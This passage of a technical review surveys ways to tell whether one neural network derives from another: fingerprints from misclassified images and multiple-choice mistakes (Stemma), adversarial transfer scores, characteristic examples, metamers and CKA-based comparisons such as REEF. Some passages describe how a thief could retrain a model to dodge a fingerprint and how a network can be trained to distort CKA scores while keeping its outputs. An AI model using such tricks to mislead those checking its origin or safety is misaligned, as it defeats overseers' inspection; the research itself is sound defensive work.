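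Misclassified images did about as well as the best methods when the thief had altered the stolen weights. They did far better than adversarial examples when the thief had trained a new model on the original's labels, but still missed over half of these new models. Starting IPGuard's adversarial examples from misclassified images raised its detection rate by about 10 percentage points. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries.

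Godinot and colleagues provide little evidence on noise as an input. None of the existing methods they survey uses unaltered random pixels. IPGuard and MetaV can start from images of random pixels, but both then optimise the images, and the paper does not report separate results for images that started as noise.

Unaltered noise is unlikely to distinguish networks well when only their labels are visible. If each network gives a single label to all noise, two networks disagree either on every noise image or on none, so queries after the first add no information. Misclassified photographs don't have this problem, because a network's mistakes vary from one photograph to the next.

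### Wrong answers as a fingerprint for language models

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so two models' replies may differ even when the models agree. Stemma therefore builds a fingerprint from a source model using multiple-choice questions, which reduce each reply to one of a few options.

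1. Take 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and ask each one four times, rotating the order of the options.
2. Keep the questions on which the source model chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders.
3. Drop the questions on which that wrong answer was, on average, less likely than its strongest competitor.
4. Drop the questions on which an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake.
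5. Rank the rest, favouring mistakes that the source makes confidently and the unrelated model rarely makes, and keep the top 40.

Building the fingerprint requires the source model's probabilities, but testing a suspect model takes only its answers to the questions. The suspect's score is the share of its 160 answers (40 questions in four orders) that repeat the source's mistakes.

In one comparison, the questions that Stemma selected distinguished a related model from an unrelated one better than random questions did. On 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's answers matched those of its instruction-tuned descendant 32 times and those of an unrelated Qwen model 21 times. On the 40 questions that Stemma selected, they matched the descendant's 39 times and the unrelated model's 10 times.

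Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The descendants included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, and one model with its refusals removed. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967, while four other black-box methods scored between 0.516 and 0.665. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Stemma recognised 87.8% of related pairs, and the other methods recognised at most 19.4%.

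Much of this lead came from the format of the prompts. The researchers fingerprinted base models with plain prompts but queried most suspects through chat templates, which made the rival methods less accurate. When they used plain prompts throughout, Model Provenance Testing, which checks how often two models continue 5,000 ordinary sentences with the same token, had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965). Stemma still recognised more related pairs at the 1% false-alarm rate (89.8% against 81.6%). Stemma copes better with chat templates, which is an advantage with commercial services, but multiple-choice mistakes don't seem to contain much more information about ancestry than ordinary continuations.

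Another rival, ZeroPrint, compares how replies change when the prompt changes slightly. It replaces a few words with similar ones, converts the prompts and replies into vectors, and estimates a matrix that relates changes in the prompt to changes in the reply. This matrix is the fingerprint. *Reading Between the Lines*, which introduced the method, justifies it with a theorem about a single unit, $Y = f(WX + K)$. Under a first-order approximation, the slope $dY/dX$ carries more than four times as much information about the weight $W$ as the output $Y$ does. But the theorem treats the input $X$ as random and unseen, whereas an investigator chooses the prompt, so it offers little support for the method. ZeroPrint beat earlier black-box methods in the paper's own experiments on LeaFBench. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, its AUC was 0.617, or 0.807 with plain prompts throughout.

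Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each step of Stemma's selection contributes, always using 40 questions.

| Questions | AUC | Related pairs recognised at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from those the source gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from those that also pass the other filters | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Highest-ranked after filtering | 0.967 | 87.8% |

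Restricting the questions to those the source model got wrong tripled the number of related pairs recognised, in line with Godinot and colleagues' results for images. The later steps together contributed even more. Many wrong answers are also common among unrelated models, because the question is ambiguous or one wrong option is especially plausible. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that these shared mistakes become more common as models improve, so the mistakes used in a fingerprint may need to be chosen more carefully for stronger models than for the small ones in this test.

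Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the method. Because the questions come from a public test, a thief could train a stolen model to answer them differently. The researchers suggest drawing the questions from several sources or writing private ones.

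## Inputs optimised on one model and tried on another

The methods of Godinot and colleagues and of Stemma search existing photographs and questions for ones that separate two models. An investigator who has the weights of one model, A, can instead make such inputs, using a program to optimise each one until A responds in a chosen way. The investigator then gives the same input to model B and judges from B's response how similar the two models are. Usually the investigator needs only B's answers, so an owner can prepare inputs on their own model and try them on a suspect's black-box service.

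The optimisation uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel of an image would affect some quantity, such as the probability of a label. The program adjusts every pixel slightly to raise or lower that quantity as desired, recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. This finds inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

| Type of input | Goal of the optimisation | What the investigator then checks |
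|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A barely visible change to a real image makes A misclassify it | Whether B misclassifies it too |
| Characteristic example | An image that began as noise gets a chosen label from A | Whether B gives it the same label |
| Metamer | An image that began as noise produces the same activations in A as a real image | Whether B, or a person, recognises it |
| Controversial stimulus | A and B give different, confident answers | Which answer people agree with |

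### Why adversarial examples transfer

For images, a common limit on adversarial changes is 8/255 of each pixel's range, or about 3%. An adversarial example made to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different design. There are two main explanations for this transfer.

One explanation for why these inputs work across models is that the models learn from similar data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that mean nothing to people but help to predict the label. Networks trained on similar photographs learn some of the same patterns, so a change that disturbs those patterns misleads them all. To test this, the researchers altered training images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, and relabelled them with that class. Nearly every label now looked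 wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

The other account attributes transfer to the models themselves. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) summarises earlier work in which transfer depended partly on how strongly the target reacts to small changes in its input and how closely the two models' gradients align. Networks of similar design may have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to the data. For example, convolution tends to preserve fine detail in an image, while attention tends to preserve coarse patterns, so they are vulnerable to different changes.

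A high transfer rate therefore suggests shared training data on the first account and a shared design on the second. It does not prove on either account that one model descends from the other.

### A similarity score based on transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer rates into a score called SAT. They applied it to 69 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, all with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For models $A$ and $B$, let $X_{AB}$ be the set of images that both classify correctly. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, the method makes one adversarial version against each model, $x_A$ and $x_B$. The score is

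$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbf{1}[B(x_A) \neq y]\big)\right\}$$

The fraction and sum give the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the other model, averaged over both directions. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every example transfers, the score is log 100, or about 4.6.

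Hwang and colleagues also compared many versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), to see what affects the score. The table shows their average scores converted back into transfer rates.

| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
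| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (all 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

The 69 models were trained on the same dataset, so shared data can't explain why transfer was so much lower between architectures than between seeds. Architecture clearly matters too. Both explanations can hold if models with different architectures learn different faint patterns from the same photographs.

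Hwang and colleagues used the scores to sort the models into ten groups. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, had the largest effect on similarity, but the design of the input layer also mattered. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, fell into a group with several transformers. Like some of them, it starts by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Another group contained five transformers and two networks without attention, all of which use patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

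The score can be useful even when each network gives all noise the same label, because transfer rates vary by degree. An investigator who can see only a suspect model's answers can measure transfer in one direction, from their own model to the suspect. Hwang and colleagues found that a similar one-way test correlated at 0.82 with the full score. But a high score is poor evidence of copying, since about two-thirds of adversarial examples transferred between networks that differed only in their starting weights.

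Hwang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that bears on JDP's premise that a training run settles into its final basin early. They compared a network trained for 180 passes through CIFAR-10 with earlier versions of itself. The transfer rate was already about 86% for the version at 20 passes, and about 96% for the one at 40. This is mildly encouraging for early checks, although the score may mostly reflect the architecture, which doesn't change during training.

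Sharing vulnerabilities is also different from making the same ordinary mistakes. Averaging two models' outputs reduces errors most when the models make different mistakes. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and this reduction in errors was only −0.32, so SAT explained about a tenth of the variation.

### Does internal similarity predict transfer?

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested whether adversarial examples transfer better between networks with similar activations. It compared 20 convolutional networks using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs internally. No attack method showed a consistent correlation between CKA and transfer. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which would make a relationship harder to detect.

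They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates. For targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate when the attack used only the source network's outputs. For all untargeted attacks together, its squared error was 25% larger than that of always guessing the average. The good predictions may not depend on CKA, because the tree's inputs also included the number of layers in each network. The tree could have used that number to identify the network and predict the usual result of attacks on it.

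The transfer rates are odd. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network they were made for, but most types appeared to succeed more often on other networks. These included methods that should transfer poorly because they look for the smallest change that fools the original network. The figures would make more sense as the share of images that the second network still classified correctly. In that case, many of the attacks barely transferred, and the tree may have learned only how accurate each network was.

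Cox and Bunzel nevertheless cite this study as showing that CKA can estimate how well black-box attacks will work. They recommend testing a new model with attacks made on at least one network with high CKA similarity to it (about 0.55 or more) and one with low similarity (about 0.35 or less). They report no experiments. In Klause and Bunzel's data, both cut-offs are about two standard deviations from the mean, so few pairs of networks would qualify. These two studies provide little evidence that CKA predicts transfer.

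### Fingerprints on either side of the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs at which its top label changes. Near the boundary, a slight change to the weights can change the label. Inputs there are useful for detecting any tampering, but not for an owner looking for altered copies. "Sensitive samples", a method from 2019, finds inputs whose outputs change easily when the weights do. Researchers later pruned copies of a network by deleting some of the weights, then tried eight such samples on them. The copies gave the original answers only 0.04% of the time.

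IPGuard also uses images near the boundary, but it is designed to recognise altered copies of a model. It did this well in Godinot and colleagues' comparison, but missed most new models trained on the original's labels. A likely reason is that a newly trained network forms its own boundary, which need not pass close to the same images.

*Characteristic Examples*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, instead uses images that lie far inside the region for one label. Making these images requires no real data.

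1. Start with random pixels and choose a label at random.
2. Adjust the pixels for 500 steps to make the owner's network more confident in that label. The aim is a loss below one in a million, which for the usual loss function means a probability above 99.9999%.
3. In the more robust versions, add small random changes to the network's weights during the optimisation. The image must then get the label from slightly altered networks as well.
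4. In the final version, also remove the image's coarsest patterns at every step, because classifiers rely on them heavily and they tend to transfer.

A suspect's score is the share of images to which it gives the chosen labels. The table shows the results for 100 images made on VGG-16, a network with 1,000 possible labels. VGG-19 is a separate network with a similar design.

| Version | Copies with 40% of weights deleted | Copies with 80% of weights deleted | VGG-19 |
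|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| With changes to the weights | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| With coarse patterns removed | 69% | 29% | 16% |
| With both | 89% | 56% | 24% |

The basic version failed for heavily pruned copies, because the unrelated VGG-19 matched the fingerprint more often than the copies did. Changing the weights during optimisation made copies easier to recognise but also raised VGG-19's score. Removing the coarse patterns lowered that score again.

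VGG-19 gave the chosen label to 47% of these images, whereas two unrelated networks would agree on a label by chance about 0.1% of the time. Since the images began as static, the optimisation on VGG-16 must have created patterns that also lead VGG-19 to the chosen label. Plain static doesn't reveal such shared patterns, because it rarely contains enough of one to determine the label.

Wang and colleagues also tested the harder case of networks that differ only in their starting weights. They made images on a small CIFAR-10 network and compared its pruned copies with 20 networks of the same design. With the best settings, copies with 95% of their weights removed matched 94% of the labels, while the independent networks matched 51% on average. The method can therefore separate copies from independent networks, although the average doesn't show how many labels the closest independent network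 matched.

In a test for false alarms, the final version perfectly separated five pruned copies of VGG-16 from seven unrelated networks. But the margin was narrow at the strongest setting, where the copies matched the labels of all 100 images and VGG-19 matched 98. The experiments covered only pruning, so they don't show whether the fingerprint survives further training.

### Metamers

A metamer is an input that looks very different from a real one but produces nearly the same activations in a network. The term comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Adversarial changes have the opposite effect, since people can't see them but they greatly alter a network's response.

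Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for image and speech networks. They recorded the activations $a$ that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network. They then started from white noise and adjusted it to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert a' - a \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

where $a'$ is the activations for the adjusted noise. In these networks, each stage depends only on what earlier stages pass to it. Once the activations match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, and the network gives the same answer to both inputs. Earlier stages can still respond differently. A metamer therefore reveals which differences the network has discarded by the chosen stage.

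Participants sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories, such as dogs or chairs. They recognised most metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell towards chance at the latest stages of every network. Many of these late metamers looked like static. For two speech networks, participants picked the spoken word from 793 options, and their accuracy also fell sharply at late stages.

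Feather and colleagues found that other networks also had trouble recognising a model's metamers, and that how well they did was a good predictor of how well people did. They conclude that each model ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from model to model.

If two networks respond differently to ordinary noise, an investigator learns little about which features each one uses. But if B can't recognise A's metamer of a dog, B must be sensitive to some difference that A discards. This happens even between networks that classify real photographs well, so the difference need not matter for ordinary tasks. The commenter on JDP's proposal had a similar worry about fingerprints that are too sensitive.

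In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these individual differences by optimising each metamer on several networks in turn. The resulting image has to satisfy all of them, which should favour features they share. Late-stage metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable, but those from a set of four ordinary convolutional networks were recognisable, including to networks not used to make them.

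The method worked less well for transformers. Metamers from four ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Those from four adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still recognised them poorly. Lukas and colleagues judged the metamers using other networks and automatic measures of image quality, and did not formally test them on people. Their "late" stage was only 80% of the way through each network, so the results don't show whether the method works at the final stages, where Feather and colleagues saw the worst recognition.

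*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) started with an image that activates one output unit, such as the one for "cup", and searched for images that keep the unit active but differ from it as much as possible at an earlier stage of processing. An evolutionary algorithm controlled an image generator, so the search didn't need gradients. The new images matched the original activation only approximately, and in one test they activated the unit 34% less, on average, than the originals.

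Twenty-five people and several other networks then classified the images. They did better on images made for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (one taught to classify adversarial examples correctly) than on those made for an ordinary one. If the adversarial training limited the overall size of the changes to an image, this advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference at deeper stages. If it instead limited the change to each pixel, recognition by other networks stayed high or even improved at deeper stages.

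The image generator used by Tausani and colleagues tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so their search would have missed the kind of static that Feather and colleagues found. Both studies still show that a network can treat very different images as equivalent, and that people and other networks often don't.

### Controversial stimuli and robust networks

A metamer made on one network may not distinguish it from another. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) instead optimised each image on two networks at once until, for example, one was confident that it showed a 3 and the other a 7. They asked people to judge hundreds of such images of handwritten digits and small objects, then measured how well each network predicted the answers. Networks that had learned what images in general look like predicted the answers better than networks trained only to assign labels,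 but none fully matched people's judgements.

These images fit JDP's information argument better than noise does, because each one is certain to separate at least two of the candidate models. But the investigator needs access to both models in advance. Two separately trained networks will also almost always disagree somewhere, so finding a disagreement doesn't show that it matters. Golan and colleagues gave the disagreements meaning by comparing them with human judgements, but a search for dangerous models would need some other standard.

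Optimised images can also show that networks are less alike than they appear to be on real photographs. A photograph contains many features that occur together, so two networks may seem similar even if they respond to different features. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) optimised images to preserve only the features a given network uses. Similarity between architectures on these images was much lower than earlier measurements had suggested, but it rose as the networks became more robust to adversarial examples.

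A low SAT score between robust networks may reflect their resistance to attack more than any difference in what they have learned. Hwang and colleagues found that five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 had an average SAT score of 3.15, equivalent to a transfer rate of only 23%, which seems to conflict with the earlier evidence. But adversarial examples often fail even on the robust network they were made for, so few can be expected to transfer.

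## Comparing internal representations with CKA and related measures

An investigator who has both models' weights can compare their activations directly, without relying on how often attacks transfer. Researchers call a layer's activations for a set of inputs its representation of those inputs. The most popular way to compare two representations is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which did not predict transfer in Klause and Bunzel's experiments.

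Comparing two networks' activations neuron by neuron doesn't work. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two training runs can produce the same feature in different neurons. A network can also spread a feature over many neurons, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons.

### What a measure should ignore

Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each neuron. Reordering the columns shouldn't change the score a good measure gives. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes other changes that researchers often don't want to affect the score, such as rotating the activations, multiplying them all by the same number, or adding a constant to each neuron. These changes aren't harmless in every case. Rotation, for example, matters if each axis has its own meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

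Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore changes that stretch some directions and shrink others. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo any such change that is reversible, so the network's output can stay the same. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives the same score to any two representations whose rows are linearly independent. With 200 prompts and a layer of 4,096 neurons, for example, such a measure would normally give every pair of models the same score, making it useless for comparing them.

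Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the amount of variation in each direction is informative. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained with different seeds end up with similar dominant directions. They therefore wanted a measure that stays the same under rotation and uniform scaling but changes when some directions are stretched more than others.

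### How CKA works

The linear version of CKA, which nearly everyone uses, takes four steps.

1. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each, as $X$ and $Y$.
2. Subtract from each neuron's activations their average over the inputs.
3. Within each network, compute the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives two tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, which are both $n$ by $n$ even if the layers have different widths. Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons leaves the tables unchanged.
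4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall size.

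There are two main alternatives. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The Procrustes distance scales both representations to a total size of 1, rotates one to fit the other as closely as it can, and measures the squared distance that remains:

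$$d = 2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

### A feature that CKA can miss

Suppose model X has one neuron, with activations $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ on four inputs. Model Y has the same neuron and a second one with activations $(a, -a, a, -a)$, where $a$ is the strength of the second feature. The two features are independent.

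Every entry of $K$ is 1 or −1, so its 16 squared entries add up to 16. The table $L$ is equal to $K$ plus $a^2$ times a similar table for the second feature. Those two tables have a dot product of zero, so $\sum K_{ij}L_{ij}$ is 16 and $\sum L_{ij}^2$ is $16(1+a^4)$. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{16}\,\sqrt{16(1+a^4)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^4}}$$

| Strength of Y's second feature | CKA | Mean canonical correlation | Procrustes distance |
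|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.0099 |

When the second feature is a tenth as strong as the first, CKA rates the models as practically identical. But the next layer of Y can multiply that feature by 100, so that it determines the output. Y can then respond differently to the first and second inputs, which X can't do because its activations for them are the same.

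A rare feature is just as easy to miss. If the second feature is as strong as the first but active on only one of 200 inputs, CKA is 0.99999. A safe model and a dangerous one could differ by such a feature. If none of the inputs activates it, no comparison of activations on those inputs will reveal the difference.

The mean canonical correlation is 1 at every strength because it only measures whether the smaller network's features are present in the larger one. It can detect weak features when the networks are the same size. If model X also had a second feature, (1, −1, −1, 1), with the same strength $a$, the mean canonical correlation would be 0.5 however small $a$ was, while CKA would be 0.9999 for $a = 0.1$. But CCA also gives a trace of random noise as much weight as a main feature.

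The Procrustes distance falls between the two. In the table's last row, it is 0.5% of its maximum, while CKA is 0.005% below a perfect score. The gap arises because, when the feature is weak, the Procrustes distance depends on the square of the feature's strength and CKA depends on the fourth power.

### What CKA detects in trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten copies of a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% to 15.1% for the five versions of CCA. The measures differed much less on transformers, where they all did reasonably well.

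A measure does better on this test if it ignores differences between seeds, but JDP's proposal needs to detect some of those differences. The copies also shared only a small part of each representation. In the last layer before the output, they shared about 10 of 64 dimensions, and 10 is the number of classes in CIFAR-10. These shared dimensions are the dominant ones, and CKA gives them the most weight.

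Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a representation can be deleted before CKA detects the change. They took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components, the independent directions in which its activations vary, starting with those that accounted for the least variation. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

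CKA did not detect the deletions until 97% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The Procrustes distance detected them at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and weighted CCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. However, weighted CCA was so sensitive to the seed that it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

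Ding and colleagues then checked whether distances between representations predict differences in behaviour. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA and CCA each had weaknesses. Some measures predicted how differently models would perform on out-of-distribution data, using only the models' activations on ordinary inputs. This is encouraging for JDP's idea that a model's internal workings reveal how it will generalise. But on one set of models, no measure did better than chance.

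### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also get a high CKA score because they received the same inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled versions of a trained image classifier by adding large random numbers to all its weights. The first layers of the two scrambled versions had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The original classifier and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored lower, at 0.95, although fine-tuning should leave most of the early features in place.

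Cui and colleagues explain that two images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even a random one. The tables $K$ and $L$ resemble each other because both resemble $K_0$, the table of similarities between the images themselves. Their correction finds the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits each table, subtracts it, and computes CKA from what remains. This lowered the score of the scrambled pair to 0.43 and that of the fine-tuned pair to 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair scored higher, as one would expect.

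A larger test compared pairs of classifiers trained on two different datasets and measured how often they scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's blocks of layers, 24% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA and 50% with the correction. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished any of the pairs from random networks.

CKA also has a bias that appears when there are few inputs and many neurons. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed it for two unrelated tables of random numbers, with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. The score was 0.976. Random vectors with that many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so $K$ and $L$ both have large entries on the diagonal, where each row's dot product with itself appears, and small entries everywhere else. The diagonals match even though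 the data are unrelated. For random tables with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the score works out at roughly

$$\frac{d}{d+n} = \frac{8192}{8192+200} \approx 0.976$$

A debiased version, which leaves out the diagonals, gave 0.001. The same bias may have contributed to the 0.99 that Cui and colleagues measured, since they used only 20 images.

Both problems are likely to be severe with meaningless inputs. Images of random pixels are nearly perpendicular once their average is removed, so any layer that roughly preserves their arrangement will produce a nearly diagonal table. Two unrelated networks could then score close to 1. Debiasing alone would not be enough, because both networks receive the same noise images, with the same small chance similarities between them.

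Another problem, in deeper layers, is that CKA scores on noise may depend on tiny variations in the activations. Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. CKA subtracts the constant part and rescales the rest, so the size of the remaining variation can't be recovered from the score. An investigator who uses noise should therefore report that size separately and check what unrelated networks score on the same noise.

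Scores also change from one set of real images to another. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The correlation between scores on one dataset and scores on another was 0.756 on average, so the scores on one dataset typically accounted for a little over half of the variation in the scores on another. Model pairs with middling scores varied the most between datasets.

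How a model had been trained affected the consistency of its scores more than its architecture or size did. Scores were most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent for models trained to classify. Photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images gave results unlike those of almost any other dataset. Noise differs from ordinary photographs more than any of these images do, so the similarity between two models on noise probably predicts their similarity on photographs even less well.

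The link between internal similarity and performance also depended on the images. On datasets about a single subject, such as flowers, models that did equally well tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity scores, perhaps because varied photographs contain more clues that a model can use to classify them correctly.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

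CKA can miss a feature, but it can also give one too much weight, as the top row of the four-input table shows. Model Y contains everything in model X, plus a strong extra feature that lowers CKA to 0.01. If the next layer ignores that feature, the two models can behave identically.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Take two identical copies of a network's activations for $n$ inputs, and in one copy move the activations for a single input further and further away. CKA then approaches

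$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $\hat x$ is the original position of the input that moved, and $D$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. With 10,000 inputs, an $\hat x$ of typical size and a $D$ of 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the inputs have exactly the same activations in both copies.

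In a real network, the activations for a single input had to move a long way to produce this effect. Moving the activations for a whole class of images produced it over a much shorter distance. When Davari and colleagues did this in a direction that kept the classes separate, CKA soon fell to nearly 0, but one simple classifier could still correctly label over 90% of both the original and the moved activations.

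Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. Researchers often display the scores between all pairs of layers as a heat map, and the training made these maps resemble pictures such as a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before the training and between 85.3% and 85.7% afterwards. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as is usual in a dispute over a stolen model.

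Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to an existing network. They had to avoid the same weakness, because with CKA as the penalty, a network could have kept the old solution and added strong, irrelevant activity. They show that when a solution occupies $k$ dimensions and the comparison uses $P$ data points, enough noise in other dimensions can push CKA down to about $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 points.

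An alternative to CKA is to measure how well a linear combination of the new network's activations predicts the old network's activations. This score stays at 1 however much noise the new network adds, because the new network still contains the old solution. Predicting the new network's activations from the old network's fails, as CKA does, because the old activations can't predict the noise.

Even so, researchers sometimes treat CKA as conclusive. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to compare language models fine-tuned on clean and corrupted data, and describes a low score as "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how a model relates its inputs to one another. Davari and colleagues' example shows that one extreme input can produce a low score.

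### REEF, a fingerprint based on CKA

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA to decide whether one language model derives from another. The investigator gives both models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model's fingerprint is its layer 18 activations for the last token of each question, and a high CKA between the two fingerprints suggests that the models are related. The method needs no training, and the two models can have different widths.

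Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B as the source. At layer 18, models derived from it had an average score of 0.997, compared with 0.222 for unrelated models. REEF still gave a score of 0.996 to Llemma, a descendant trained on a further 700 billion tokens, about a third as much as Llama-2's original training. The weight-based method ICS gave Llemma only 0.23. REEF also recognised descendants after most of their weights had been pruned. However, three of its scores for the merged model FuseChat match three of its scores for the pruned models to four decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so the FuseChat results are unreliable.

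The gap between related and unrelated models depended on the questions used. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

Tang and colleagues repeated the test on seven more models, mostly newer ones, along with a version of each trained to follow instructions. They counted the two versions of each model as related and all other pairs as unrelated.

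| Test | Average for related models | Average for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B as source | 0.997 | 0.222 |
| Tang and colleagues, ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Tang and colleagues, debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

In the new test, every unrelated pair scored above 0.5 with ordinary CKA. REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so this cut-off would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated. Debiasing did not solve the problem, because the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was still closer to a separately trained Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

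To find the source of the similarity, Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of the seven base models with random numbers. The average debiased score between different models fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training accounts for some of the similarity, probably because developers train their models on similar text for similar purposes. The remaining 0.46 can't come from anything the models learned. It may partly reflect the fact that the models were given the same questions, an effect Cui and colleagues found with shared images.

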